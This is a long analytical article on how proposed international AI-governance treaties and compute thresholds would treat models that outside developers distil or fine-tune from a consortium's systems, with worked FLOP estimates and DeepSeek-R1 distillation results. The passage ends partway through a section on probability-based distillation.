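# Distillation and fine-tuning of an international AI consortium's models by outside developers

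## What an exclusive AI consortium would reserve, and how its models reach outsiders

Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence would give one secure international consortium the sole right to develop the most capable systems. No such consortium exists. Under these proposals, governments would agree on a limit and forbid everyone except the consortium to develop AI beyond it. The work beyond the limit is the consortium's reserved frontier. Companies, state bodies, universities and individuals outside the consortium ("outside developers") could still develop AI below the limit.

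Outside developers often build on existing models instead of starting from nothing, which makes the line less clear. A developer can train a small model on text written by a much stronger one, or take someone else's finished model and train it a little further. If the original model came from the consortium, it is debatable whether the developer has done frontier work and so broken the rule. On one view the developer has not, because the rule forbids large training runs and this was a small one. On the opposite view the developer has, because governments would create the monopoly to keep dangerous capability in one guarded place, and a model made from the consortium's own may carry some of that capability out.

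### Making one model from another

Current AI models are large networks of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a strength, a number called a weight, and training adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. Anyone who holds the weights can run and alter the model without permission. Developers give a model's size as its number of parameters, which is roughly its number of weights.

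The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, the developer trains the network on an enormous and varied body of text or other data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning trains the existing weights further, usually on much less data. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images.

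In distillation, by contrast, the developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). In the simplest version, the developer writes a large set of questions, collects the teacher's answers, and trains the student to give the same answers. The student can have a quite different design from the teacher, and the developer needs only the teacher's text outputs, not its weights. A model produced by distillation or fine-tuning is a derived model.

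Companies commonly sell access to their strongest models through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a request and receives the model's output, while the weights stay on the owner's machines. Some owners also let customers fine-tune a model through the API. The customer can then use the adapted model but never receives its weights.

### The MAGIC proposal

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed an early and uncompromising plan for a consortium in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches or beats people at most intellectual work. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. It would keep its sensitive systems off the internet, vet its scientists and bind them to secrecy. The paper expressly leaves aside whether governments would agree to this and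 what laws they would need.

The consortium's monopoly would cover training runs above a set amount of compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10^24 FLOP. Member states would require cloud-computing companies to block any training run above the limit, check on one another's enforcement, and restrict the export of AI chips to states that did not join.

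They also suggest a two-step version, taken from *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce* (2023) by Conjecture, the AI company where Miotti then worked. Runs that reach a lower "Frontier Threshold" would need official oversight, with reports and audits. Runs that reach a higher "Horizon Threshold", where the reserved frontier begins, would be illegal by default. Miotti (2023) states the scheme more neatly in *Taking control*. Only MAGIC may develop AI above 10^24 FLOP. In a band below that, developers must first convince a regulator that their system is safe. Below that band, MAGIC does not interfere.

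The 2023 threshold of 10^24 FLOP, which Miotti described as around the size of ChatGPT, is now out of date. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, puts the largest training run of known size at about 5×10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. It also finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If a consortium opened now with the 2023 threshold, many existing models would already exceed it.

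Compute is a practical measure because chips are physical objects that inspectors can find, every type of AI model needs them, and cloud companies already record how customers use them. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. If developers learn to reach the same capability with less compute, a fixed limit will permit increasingly capable models. The researchers propose lowering the limit over time, but acknowledge that a compute threshold may become unworkable as advanced models get smaller and cheaper to build.

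The MAGIC paper does not mention distillation or fine-tuning, two ways of getting a capable model cheaply, nor does it mention API access or the release of weights. It reserves research "beyond a defined capability level" to MAGIC and calls for "nonproliferation of AI models everywhere else", and both phrases might be read to cover a derived model. But the only test it supplies is the size of a training run. A footnote cites other work on calculating the thresholds, including a proposal that would add in the compute of earlier models, but the paper does not adopt that rule. Miotti has no rule for derived models either.

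Hausenloy and colleagues worry that if MAGIC's researchers found a way to get the same capability from a smaller model, outsiders might apply the method to the largest existing models and make them far stronger. They therefore want MAGIC to vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states. They do not consider that outsiders could also gain capability from a working model's answers.

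The gap would matter less if small models were harmless. The paper's conclusion comes close to assuming this when it describes models below the frontier threshold as acting under supervision and largely controllable by people. That description was fair for most small models in 2023, but it is a weaker assumption for a small model distilled from a much larger one. How much a small model gains from distillation is an empirical question, and the models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025 provide evidence on it.

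### Estimating the compute

Two rules of thumb show how a derived model fares under a limit like MAGIC's. Both go back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a study of how language models improve with size. Language models handle text in tokens, pieces about as long as a short word. To process one token, a model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters performs about 2N operations. Training adds a backward pass, the calculation of how each weight should change, which costs about twice as much again, or 4N. That gives:

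- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- compute to generate text ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

The estimates leave out some computation that grows with the length of the text the model processes. This is small at ordinary lengths but can become large for very long documents. Many recent models also divide the network into parts and use only a few of them for each token. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes for its database, counts only those active parts. The factors otherwise remain useful, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for methods of predicting how models scale, still uses the factor of six.

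Even Epoch AI's most confident estimates of training compute have a margin of error of a factor of three in either direction. An inspector relying on outside estimates could not reliably tell a run of 7×10^23 FLOP from one just over 10^24, and would need the developer's records.

An invented case, called the distilled example, shows what the rules of thumb imply. An outside developer pre-trains a student model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, then trains it on 4 billion tokens that a consortium model, the teacher, generated. The teacher has 500 billion active parameters and took 10^26 FLOP to train.

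| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the student | 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion | 7.2×10^23 |
| Generating the teacher's text | 2 × 500 billion × 4 billion | 4×10^21 |
| Training the student on that text | 6 × 8 billion × 4 billion | 1.9×10^20 |
| Training the teacher, earlier | given | 10^26 |

Without the last row, the total is about 7.2×10^23 FLOP, which is under MAGIC's suggested limit. Distilling the teacher into the student takes the least compute of any step in the table, less than a three-thousandth of what the student's pre-training takes. A developer who starts from someone else's trained 8-billion-parameter model can skip that pre-training.

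Lowering the limit does little about this. To forbid the distilled example, the consortium would have to set the limit below 7.2×10^23 FLOP, which would also forbid pre-training a similar model on ordinary text without a teacher. To forbid the distillation step alone, it would have to set the limit below 1.9×10^20 FLOP. By the same arithmetic, a model of 1.5 billion parameters on the standard training schedule of Kaplan and colleagues took about 10^21 FLOP, so a limit that low would have stopped ordinary research in 2020. The alternative is to count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total, which would put the student at 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit. Treaty drafts disagree about whether to count this way.

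The fine-tuning example has a different result. The consortium has released a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, and an outside developer fine-tunes it with another 2×10^24. MAGIC's limit forbids this run because the fine-tuning alone uses twice the permitted compute. But that is a lot of compute for fine-tuning. With a hundredth as much, 2×10^22 FLOP, the developer would have stayed well within the limit while adapting a model whose original training used ten times the limit.

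### The lawful routes out

Outside developers can derive models only from what the consortium makes available. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes two ways a related scheme, a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, could share a model. Users in the participating countries could send requests to a central API. Alternatively, the partnership could give the model itself to a licensed body in a participating state, and that body could fine-tune it and run its own API. A more open consortium could publish the weights for anyone to download.

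The consortium keeps a good deal of control when it sells or shares outputs through an API. It can log requests, refuse customers, cap usage, or withdraw the model. But it cannot take back text it has already delivered, and the 4 billion tokens in the distilled example would fit on a memory stick.

Once the weights are public, there are no requests to log. Bengio and colleagues call such releases irreversible because people who have downloaded the model still have it even if websites delete their copies, and the developer cannot make them install a fix. Outsiders who hold the weights can also distill the model in private by running it as a teacher. Transferring the weights to licensed bodies is safer than publishing them, but every licensee then has a full copy to guard.

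Theft is a separate problem because it breaks the rule however the treaty defines the frontier. Preventing it requires better security, and a definition of derived models would add little. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen model weights. Customers who get API access under false pretences are harder to classify, because the consortium agreed to serve them but was deceived.

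### Why a consortium would open its models at all

A consortium that released nothing would avoid distillation and fine-tuning by outside developers, but it would struggle to attract members. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed agreements that includes MAGIC, treats shared AI resources as a way to attract states that are not leading AI development. Hausenloy and colleagues rely on the same incentive and promise to distribute the benefits equitably among members.

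Promises of benefits may not satisfy states that want the technology itself. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) describes countries without their own frontier models as facing a choice between dependency and weakness. One risk of relying on foreign systems is that the supplier will hold back its best capabilities. The paper discusses American and Chinese suppliers, but a consortium that kept its strongest models to itself would put every outsider, and perhaps its junior members, in much the same position.

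How much sharing conflicts with exclusivity depends on what the consortium shares. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC to begin with narrow scientific systems, like Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and with results such as medical treatments. These are fairly safe to share because they don't help outsiders train a language model to write software, for example. Later, if MAGIC judges its systems safe enough, it would move on to general-purpose ones that could automate much of the economic work in member states. Outside developers could use each answer from such a system to train their own models. Hausenloy and colleagues argue for sharing scientific results on the grounds that giving information to one more member costs little or nothing, but it is just as cheap for an outside developer to copy a general-purpose model's answers.

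The paper recognises a conflict between inclusion and security, and proposes that many countries join the ban while few people take part in the most advanced research. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) similarly advises restricting membership and protecting information in joint research on AI safety, since such research could spread technology with military as well as civilian uses. These are sensible precautions for controlling access to the research, but they do not settle who may query the finished model or how many queries they may make.

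A consortium could try to prevent distillation by limiting how much outsiders query its models, as companies already do. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that firms may restrict API access to prevent others from imitating their models, and that these restrictions can rule out socially valuable uses. The paper proposes an international collaborative partly to support such uses, but a consortium that limited access as tightly as a wary company would rule them out too. A looser limit would do little to prevent distillation. Spread over a year, the 4 billion tokens in the distilled example come to about 11 million a day, which a large business could easily use for ordinary work.

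## How draft treaties would count a distilled or fine-tuned model

MAGIC has no rule on whether a derived model breaks the consortium's monopoly. Other proposals have rules for derived models, but as part of a worldwide cap on AI training, a halt to it, or ordinary national regulation. Like MAGIC, these schemes limit training compute, so they need rules on which operations count. The proposals differ mainly in how they treat inherited compute, meaning the compute used to train the earlier models from which a derived model was made.

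### Counting everything behind a model

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) counts the most compute. Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, wants governments to cap the compute that anyone may put into a model. An appendix defines the total as every computation that could have changed the model's output if its own result had been different. That covers training the model and preparing its data. If another model wrote some of the data, the total also includes that model's training, and the training of any earlier models that helped produce it in the same way. Doubtful computations count unless there is a clear reason to think they had no effect.

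For a fine-tuned model, the total is the computation used for the original training, the fine-tuning and the preparation of the new data. The fine-tuned example comes to 1.2×10^25 FLOP. For a distilled model, the total includes the training of both student and teacher. The distilled example comes to about 1.007×10^26 FLOP, more than 99% of it from the teacher's training.

Aguirre stops tracing where a person has significantly changed the input, and leaves out discarded trial models. But the count is not proportional to how much a student learned. It includes all 10^26 of the teacher's FLOP whether the student trained on 4 billion tokens of the teacher's text or 4,000. The total is an upper bound on the compute that could have shaped a model, and it can be very loose.

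Under this count, both examples far exceed MAGIC's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Both pass under Aguirre's own illustrative limit of 10^27, which is one of the loosest in this literature even though Aguirre's count is the strictest. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that four name a strict limit, one at 10^24, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. Negotiators who agreed on how to count would still have most of their disagreement to resolve, because the counting rule matters only for some limits. It affects whether the distilled example is allowed only if the limit lies between about 7×10^23 and 10^26, and whether the fine-tuned example is allowed only if the limit lies between 2×10^24 and 1.2×10^25.

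### A halt that counts each training run

The most detailed draft text comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects that AI far more capable than people would lead to human extinction if built with anything like today's methods. Under their agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops everyone, including themselves, from training more capable general-purpose systems. The agreement is not a plan for a consortium, and a "globally-monitored AI development project" appears only among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, perhaps decades later.

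The draft defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, and it names fine-tuning explicitly. Post-training means any run after a model's pre-training, and also any training of a model that existed before the agreement. The limits are:

- above 10^24 FLOP, all training runs are forbidden
- above 10^23 FLOP, post-training runs are forbidden
- above 10^22 FLOP, any run that is still permitted needs approval and monitoring
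- below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission.

Scher and colleagues added the separate limit on post-training because of models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and the weights of many were public. The coalition could not stop people from using those models, but it could stop large changes to them.

To get approval for a run above 10^22 FLOP, the government concerned must report the code, all the training data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors on site must both agree in writing. The run may use only techniques on an approved list, which the coalition's technical staff would keep. The draft's definition of AI methods includes ways of generating data, so the staff could leave distillation off the list.

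The draft does not count inherited compute. In the distilled example, the student's pre-training takes 7.2×10^23 FLOP, which is legal but needs approval. Training on the teacher's text takes 1.9×10^20 FLOP, about a fiftieth of the amount at which monitoring begins. A developer who started from an existing 8-billion-parameter model would therefore avoid monitoring, and could train on about 200 billion tokens of teacher text before needing permission. The largest cluster the draft allows outside monitored buildings is equivalent to 16 Nvidia H100 chips. At the speed the MIRI team estimates, it would finish training on the example's 4 billion tokens in under four hours.

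This gap matters less under a halt than it would under a consortium. Under a halt, nobody trains a stronger teacher, so students can only catch up with models that already exist, which the MIRI team did not consider dangerous in the relevant sense when it wrote. A consortium would keep building stronger teachers, and with each one an outsider could get a more capable student from the same unmonitored training run. A treaty for a consortium therefore could not adopt these limits unchanged.

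The draft is much stricter on the fine-tuned example. The fine-tuning uses 2×10^24 FLOP, which is twenty times the post-training limit. A run with a hundredth as much compute would be legal but need approval. It is unclear in the draft whether the compute of successive runs is added together, so a developer might try to split one forbidden run into several permitted ones.

*A Narrow Path* (2025), a plan by Miotti and colleagues, handles modifications differently. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it forbids training above 10^27 FLOP and requires a licence above 10^25. It sets no FLOP threshold for changes to a finished model, but requires a licence for modifications that increase the model's capabilities. That would seem to cover both examples, since people usually distil or fine-tune a model to make it better at something. It would also cover much harmless work, unless the regulator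 set a minimum increase.

### Adjusting the limit for what derived models save

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) tried to estimate how much a derived model gains and to adjust its compute count to match. They wrote about European and American thresholds, above which a developer has to report and test a model. Any error in their figures would have more serious consequences under a treaty that forbids models above its limit.

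They would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the compute that trained the original model. The figure comes from the 2022 "Chinchilla" study by Hoffmann and colleagues of how language models improve with compute. The study measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts text. Pistillo and Villalobos put the random variation in loss at about 1%, so they need a fall of about 2% to be 95% confident that a model has really improved. They take loss to be proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. To bring loss down to 98% of its old value, compute has to grow by a factor of

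0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4%, which they round up to 15%.

The calculation is sound on its assumptions, but it describes more training of the same general kind. Fine-tuning usually concentrates on selected data, and much smaller amounts of training can matter. In their footnotes, Pistillo and Villalobos mention a technique that greatly improved performance on particular tasks with 0.1–1% of the original compute. They also plot three families of fine-tuned models, one specialised in mathematics, that all used less than 10% and so would be exempt. They accept this because they want to catch disguised retraining and leave ordinary adaptation alone. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face alone listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models, far more than a regulator could follow. Still, 15% is the smallest general improvement they could reliably detect, and a smaller one might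 be dangerous.

Their example of the rule also seems wrong. They write that the 15% rule would make models trained with 1.5×10^25 FLOP subject to the American threshold of 10^26. Adding 15% to such a model brings it only to about 1.7×10^25. A model would need to have taken at least about 8.7×10^25 FLOP to train for a 15% addition to bring it over the threshold.

The rule was designed for original models that are under the limit, so it fits a consortium's released models awkwardly. The natural way to adapt it is to treat light fine-tuning as use of the released model and heavy fine-tuning as new development. The fine-tuned example, at 20%, would then be forbidden. But a run of 1.2×10^24 FLOP on the same model would be exempt at 12%, even though that run alone exceeds MAGIC's limit. The distilled example would easily qualify for the exemption, because so little of its compute is used on the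 teacher's text.

For distillation, Pistillo and Villalobos offer two other rules. One covers any student model, however small, whose teacher is over the limit. Any model from the reserved frontier is over the limit by definition, so in a consortium treaty this rule would in effect ban distilling the consortium's strongest models. It is easier to apply than Aguirre's sum, because inspectors need to know only which model was the teacher. But it covers only direct students of a model over the limit. If someone trained another model on the distilled example's outputs, that model's teacher would have taken 7.2×10^23 FLOP to train, which is under the limit, so the rule would not apply. Aguirre's sum would still include the compute used to train the consortium's model.

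The other rule divides the limit by the factor by which distillation reduces training compute, which they put at up to about ten. MAGIC's limit would fall to 10^23 FLOP for distilled models, and the distilled example would exceed it sevenfold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) had earlier suggested a buffer of about the same size for all models, to allow for improvements made after pre-training. With a general buffer, inspectors would not have to establish who distilled what, but models that exceed the lower limit would be forbidden even if they were not distilled.

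Any lower limit is harder to police. Scher and colleagues estimate that 100 H100 chips would need about 117 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, which implies about 12 days to reach 10^23. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a cluster of that size fits in a 12-metre shipping container, with no outside cooling equipment to reveal it. They judge that satellites reliably find only facilities at least about a hundred times larger.

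### Where the factor of ten comes from

The evidence that distillation cuts training compute tenfold is too weak to support the rule. Some of it measures model size rather than compute. TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher BERT, a Google language model from 2018, and DistilBERT is 40% smaller. Pistillo and Villalobos infer "ten times less compute" from "ten times smaller", but that follows only if student and teacher train on the same number of tokens.

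Other figures compare a student's compute with its teacher's. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4, took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute, and the paper gives a factor of 50 for another student, MiniMA. These figures represent savings only if the student is as good as the teacher. Setting a threshold requires a different ratio, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability without a teacher divided by the compute needed with one.

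Three of the sources come closer to that. In a 2018 study, software agents that learned partly from already trained agents matched an agent trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. Later work on reusing trained agents found savings of 10 to 15 times for matching the earlier agent, but only 2 to 5 times for surpassing it. Both studies used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and neither distilled language models. Pistillo and Villalobos plot only one direct comparison for distilled language models, using data from 2023. In it, the best distilled models matched undistilled ones with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5.

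The figure of ten is therefore a guess, well above the only like-for-like figure for language models. Pistillo and Villalobos do qualify it with "up to", and they acknowledge that the experiments weren't designed to measure compute savings. The experiments also date from 2018 to 2023 and used models that are small by current standards. A much stronger teacher might well save its students more compute.

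The choice of factor can determine whether a model is legal. With a factor of 2.5 instead of ten, MAGIC's limit for distilled models would be 4×10^23 FLOP, and the distilled example would still exceed it. If the developer halved the student's pre-training to 7.5 trillion tokens, the total would be about 3.6×10^23 FLOP, which is legal with a factor of 2.5 but not with a factor of ten.

### Free and paid-for resources

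Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, approach the count as an accountant might. They propose seven principles for any law that sets a threshold:

- count everything the developer spends on the way to the final system, including a teacher's training
- leave out resources that were already free and openly available
- leave out work that only reduces risks to society
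- accept reasonable estimates
- require itemised reports that others can audit
- set separate thresholds for cost and for compute
- update the standards regularly.

Leaving teacher models out of the count has been called the "distillation loophole". For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek's widely quoted budget of $6 million for its V3 model left out the cost of R1, the stronger model from which V3 had partly learned.

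In that example, one company trained both models. It is less clear what Casper and colleagues would count when an outside developer buys answers from a consortium. They include purchases, but the compute behind a purchased answer could mean the teacher's entire training or only generating the text. The distilled model's total would include the teacher's 10^26 FLOP if training counts, but would be about 7.24×10^23 FLOP, under MAGIC's limit, if only generation does. Treaty drafters would have to define which compute counts for purchased answers.

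They argue that an open model is a free resource that gives everyone the same starting point, so its training should not count against whoever builds on it. Without an exception, though, a developer could publish a half-finished model and then continue from it, and the earlier training would not count. They suggest that regulators still count anything the developer itself released within, say, the previous six months. They leave open how to treat further training of an open model that is already over the threshold, as in the fine-tuned example. If the exemption applied, only the 2×10^24 FLOP of fine-tuning would count.

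### The examples under each rule

The table uses MAGIC's limit of 10^24 FLOP for any rule that has no limit of its own. The last column covers the lighter fine-tuning run of 2×10^22 FLOP.

| Rule | Distilled example | Fine-tuned example | Lighter fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, new training only | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Aguirre's count with MAGIC's limit | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
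| Aguirre's count with his own limit of 10^27 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Scher and colleagues | Allowed with approval; none needed for the distillation step alone | Forbidden | Allowed with approval |
| *A Narrow Path*, as Koopmanschap and Barten describe it | Licence if capability rises | Licence if capability rises | Licence if capability rises |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, 15% rule | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
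| Pistillo and Villalobos, teacher over the limit | Forbidden | Not covered | Not covered |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, limit divided by ten | Forbidden | Not covered | Not covered |
| Casper and colleagues | Forbidden if the teacher's training counts, otherwise allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |

With limits near 10^24 FLOP, a rule would forbid the distilled example only if it added the teacher's compute to the student's or set a lower limit for models distilled from the teacher.

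If a treaty combined Aguirre's count with a low limit, every adaptation of the released model would be illegal, however light the fine-tuning, because the model itself is already over the limit. That would include the hospital's X-ray reader. A consortium would be unlikely to publish weights on those terms. To release anything trained above the limit, it would need some version of the exemption Casper and colleagues propose, or a limit on added compute like the MIRI team's.

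### Trivial models, web text and unknown teachers

Counting a teacher model's compute toward its student can put a tiny model over a treaty's limit. Suppose a company trains a spam filter with 100 million parameters on 10 million tokens of email that a consortium model has sorted. The training takes about 6×10^15 FLOP, which is negligible. Under Aguirre's count, the filter inherits the consortium model's 10^26 FLOP and exceeds MAGIC's limit. A rule that covers every student of an over-limit teacher would also cover the filter.

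In another appendix, on legal liability, Aguirre proposes exempting developers from the strictest liability if their AI is weak, narrow in scope or unable to do much without a person. A treaty could exempt the same kinds of model from counting inherited compute, though inspectors would then have to judge what each model can do. A simpler rule would count inherited compute only for students whose own training, including any pre-training by someone else, exceeded 10^22 FLOP. This would exempt the spam filter but not the distilled example. Scher and colleagues thought models trained with 10^22 FLOP had so far been innocuous, but they were not considering students of a much stronger teacher, so a consortium would have to test whether such students are innocuous too.

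Web text is harder to account for, because developers pre-train models on it and some of it now comes from chatbots. If the count traces every such passage back to the model that wrote it, almost any new language model inherits the compute of several leading systems. Aguirre's cut-off would help in principle, because chatbot text that a person had significantly changed would carry no inherited compute. Text pasted unchanged would still carry all of it, though, and nobody could tell the two apart across trillions of tokens.

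The exemption for free resources would remove ordinary web pages from the count, but it creates another loophole. Someone could buy 4 billion tokens of a consortium model's answers and post them online, and any other developer could then train on them for free. The six-month exception would not close this loophole, because it covers only what a developer released itself. A treaty could instead count a teacher model only when its outputs make up more than a set amount of the training data, or when the developer collected them on purpose. Either version would exclude incidental web text and still cover the distilled example, but would lead to disputes about amounts or motives.

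The teacher's compute need not be known exactly. Casper and colleagues would accept estimates where a closed model's owner has not published the figure, and a consortium could publish the figures for its own models. Precision matters little in the distilled example, because an estimate three times too low would still put the student more than thirty times over MAGIC's limit.

Any of these rules would be hard to enforce against a developer who conceals the teacher altogether. Above 10^22 FLOP, the MIRI draft lets inspectors examine the training data, where they might find text generated by the teacher. Below that threshold, they would have to find signs of the teacher in the finished model.

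### Judging the model by what it can do

These difficulties all come from using a model's history as a stand-in for its abilities. The spam filter and the distilled example inherit the same compute, but one sorts email and the other might write software. A regulator could instead test whether the finished model can do anything the treaty reserves to the consortium. Web text and secret teachers would then not matter, because a model that gained nothing dangerous from them would pass.

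The MIRI team agrees that capability would be the better measure, but objects in a separate post on its choice of limits that developers learn a model's capabilities only after training it, when it may be too late to contain a dangerous one. Researchers can predict fairly well how loss falls with compute, but not at what loss a model could, for example, automate AI research. These predictions are also based on fixed algorithms and data, and both are improving quickly. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by about a factor of three each year, and suspects that it falls faster. Because nobody knows at what point models become dangerous, MIRI argues for low limits that apply before training starts.

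That argument is strongest for a model more capable than any before it. It is weaker for most students, because the consortium has already trained and tested the teacher. If a teacher cannot help anyone design a pathogen, a student that only imitates it probably cannot either. The teacher's abilities do not strictly limit the student's, though. In the 2018 study of software agents, the students went on to beat an agent trained from scratch by 42%, and a developer can always train a distilled model further by other methods. A consortium could still decide in advance which of its models are harmless and let outsiders distil only those. It would then be using a capability test before the student exists, which MIRI considers impossible for new frontier models.

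Testing the student model is less dependable. MIRI notes that tests often fail to show everything a model can do or to predict how it will behave in use. Heim and Koessler recommend judging a model after it has been improved with the best available techniques, rather than straight after pre-training. Those techniques get better over time, so an outside developer's model could pass its test and become dangerous a year later without any change to its original training.

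The draft treaties use both compute and capability. The licence in *A Narrow Path* depends on capability from the start. The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, sets its limits in FLOP, but the coalition's staff could pause a run that showed worrying abilities, and could test models from declared runs to see whether the limits should change. The staff can test only the models they hear about, though, and developers have to declare only runs above 10^22 FLOP. Distilling a consortium model into an existing 8-billion-parameter student takes a fiftieth of that, so developers would not have to declare it.

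## DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller models trained on its output

The treaty drafts differ in how much they assume a student model gains from its teacher. In January 2025 DeepSeek published unusually detailed evidence on this question when it released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and six smaller models that it had trained on the same kind of reasoning. DeepSeek owned the teacher, so the results do not depend on the dispute over whether Chinese companies have distilled American models.

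### The teacher and its students

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained its own V3-Base model by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. V3-Base has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that earlier training took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, more than three times MAGIC's suggested limit.

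To train the smaller models, DeepSeek assembled 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens. About 600,000 were worked solutions, mostly in mathematics and programming. An intermediate version of R1 tried each problem several times, and DeepSeek kept only the correct attempts. The other 200,000 covered tasks like writing and translation, and drew on V3's training data. DeepSeek then fine-tuned six open models on the whole set, going through it two or three times. Four of the models were from Alibaba's Qwen family and two were from Meta's Llama family.

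The table gives the percentage of correct answers on AIME 2024 (an American school mathematics competition), MATH-500 (easier mathematics problems), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems).

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student, 70 billion parameters | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
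| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

Even the smallest student beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AIME, where GPT-4o scored 9.3%, but the student did much worse than GPT-4o on the science questions. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026) reports that an undistilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 10% on AIME and 30.4% on GPQA Diamond. Distillation raised these scores to 50.4% and 49%.

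That student closely resembles the distilled example. Its pre-training took about 7.5×10^23 FLOP, and three passes through DeepSeek's data would add about 6×10^20 FLOP, less than a thousandth as much. Those passes would take around 450 hours on a single H100 chip at the speed Wani and colleagues assume. DeepSeek used about 5,000 GPU-hours to generate the data and puts the cost at $10,000.

Wani and colleagues also estimate that making a distilled 8-billion-parameter model takes less than 1/2,000 of the compute needed to train an ordinary one. That figure is misleading because it leaves out the student's pre-training. They also assume 750 tokens per sample, about a seventh of the average DeepSeek reports. When all training is counted, a distilled model takes slightly more compute than the model it started from.

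DeepSeek also tested how well a 32-billion-parameter model could do without a teacher by applying reinforcement learning directly to the Qwen base model for more than 10,000 steps. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA Diamond, while the distilled version of the same base model scored 72.6% and 62.1%. DeepSeek concluded that small models might not match distillation even with enormous amounts of reinforcement learning. That was too pessimistic for models of this size. Four months later, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored 81.4% on AIME, using a better base model and several stages of training, including reinforcement learning.

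Newer distilled models have superseded the R1 students. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (May 2025), the distilled Qwen3-8B scored 76.0% on AIME 2024 and 62.0% on GPQA Diamond, about level with R1's 32-billion-parameter student. Another distilled model, which uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, scored 80.4% on AIME 2024, just above R1. These results came partly from better distillation and partly from more pre-training. Alibaba had pre-trained the models on 36 trillion tokens, which works out to about 1.7×10^24 FLOP for Qwen3-8B. MAGIC's limit would forbid that pre-training with or without a teacher model.

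### Text, probabilities and grading

DeepSeek trained its smaller models on text that R1 had generated, but a teacher model can also supply the probabilities behind each token. At each position in a text, a language model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Software then picks one token, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities. An ordinary API returns the chosen tokens without the probabilities.

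One method of distillation uses the full set of probabilities. Teacher and student read the same text, and training moves the student's probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give the standard loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss = −τ² × Σ p_T(a) × log p_S(a)

The sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary, and p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities for that token. Both models divide their scores by the temperature, τ, before converting them to probabilities. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, so unlikely tokens count for more. Busbridge and colleagues got their best students with τ = 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

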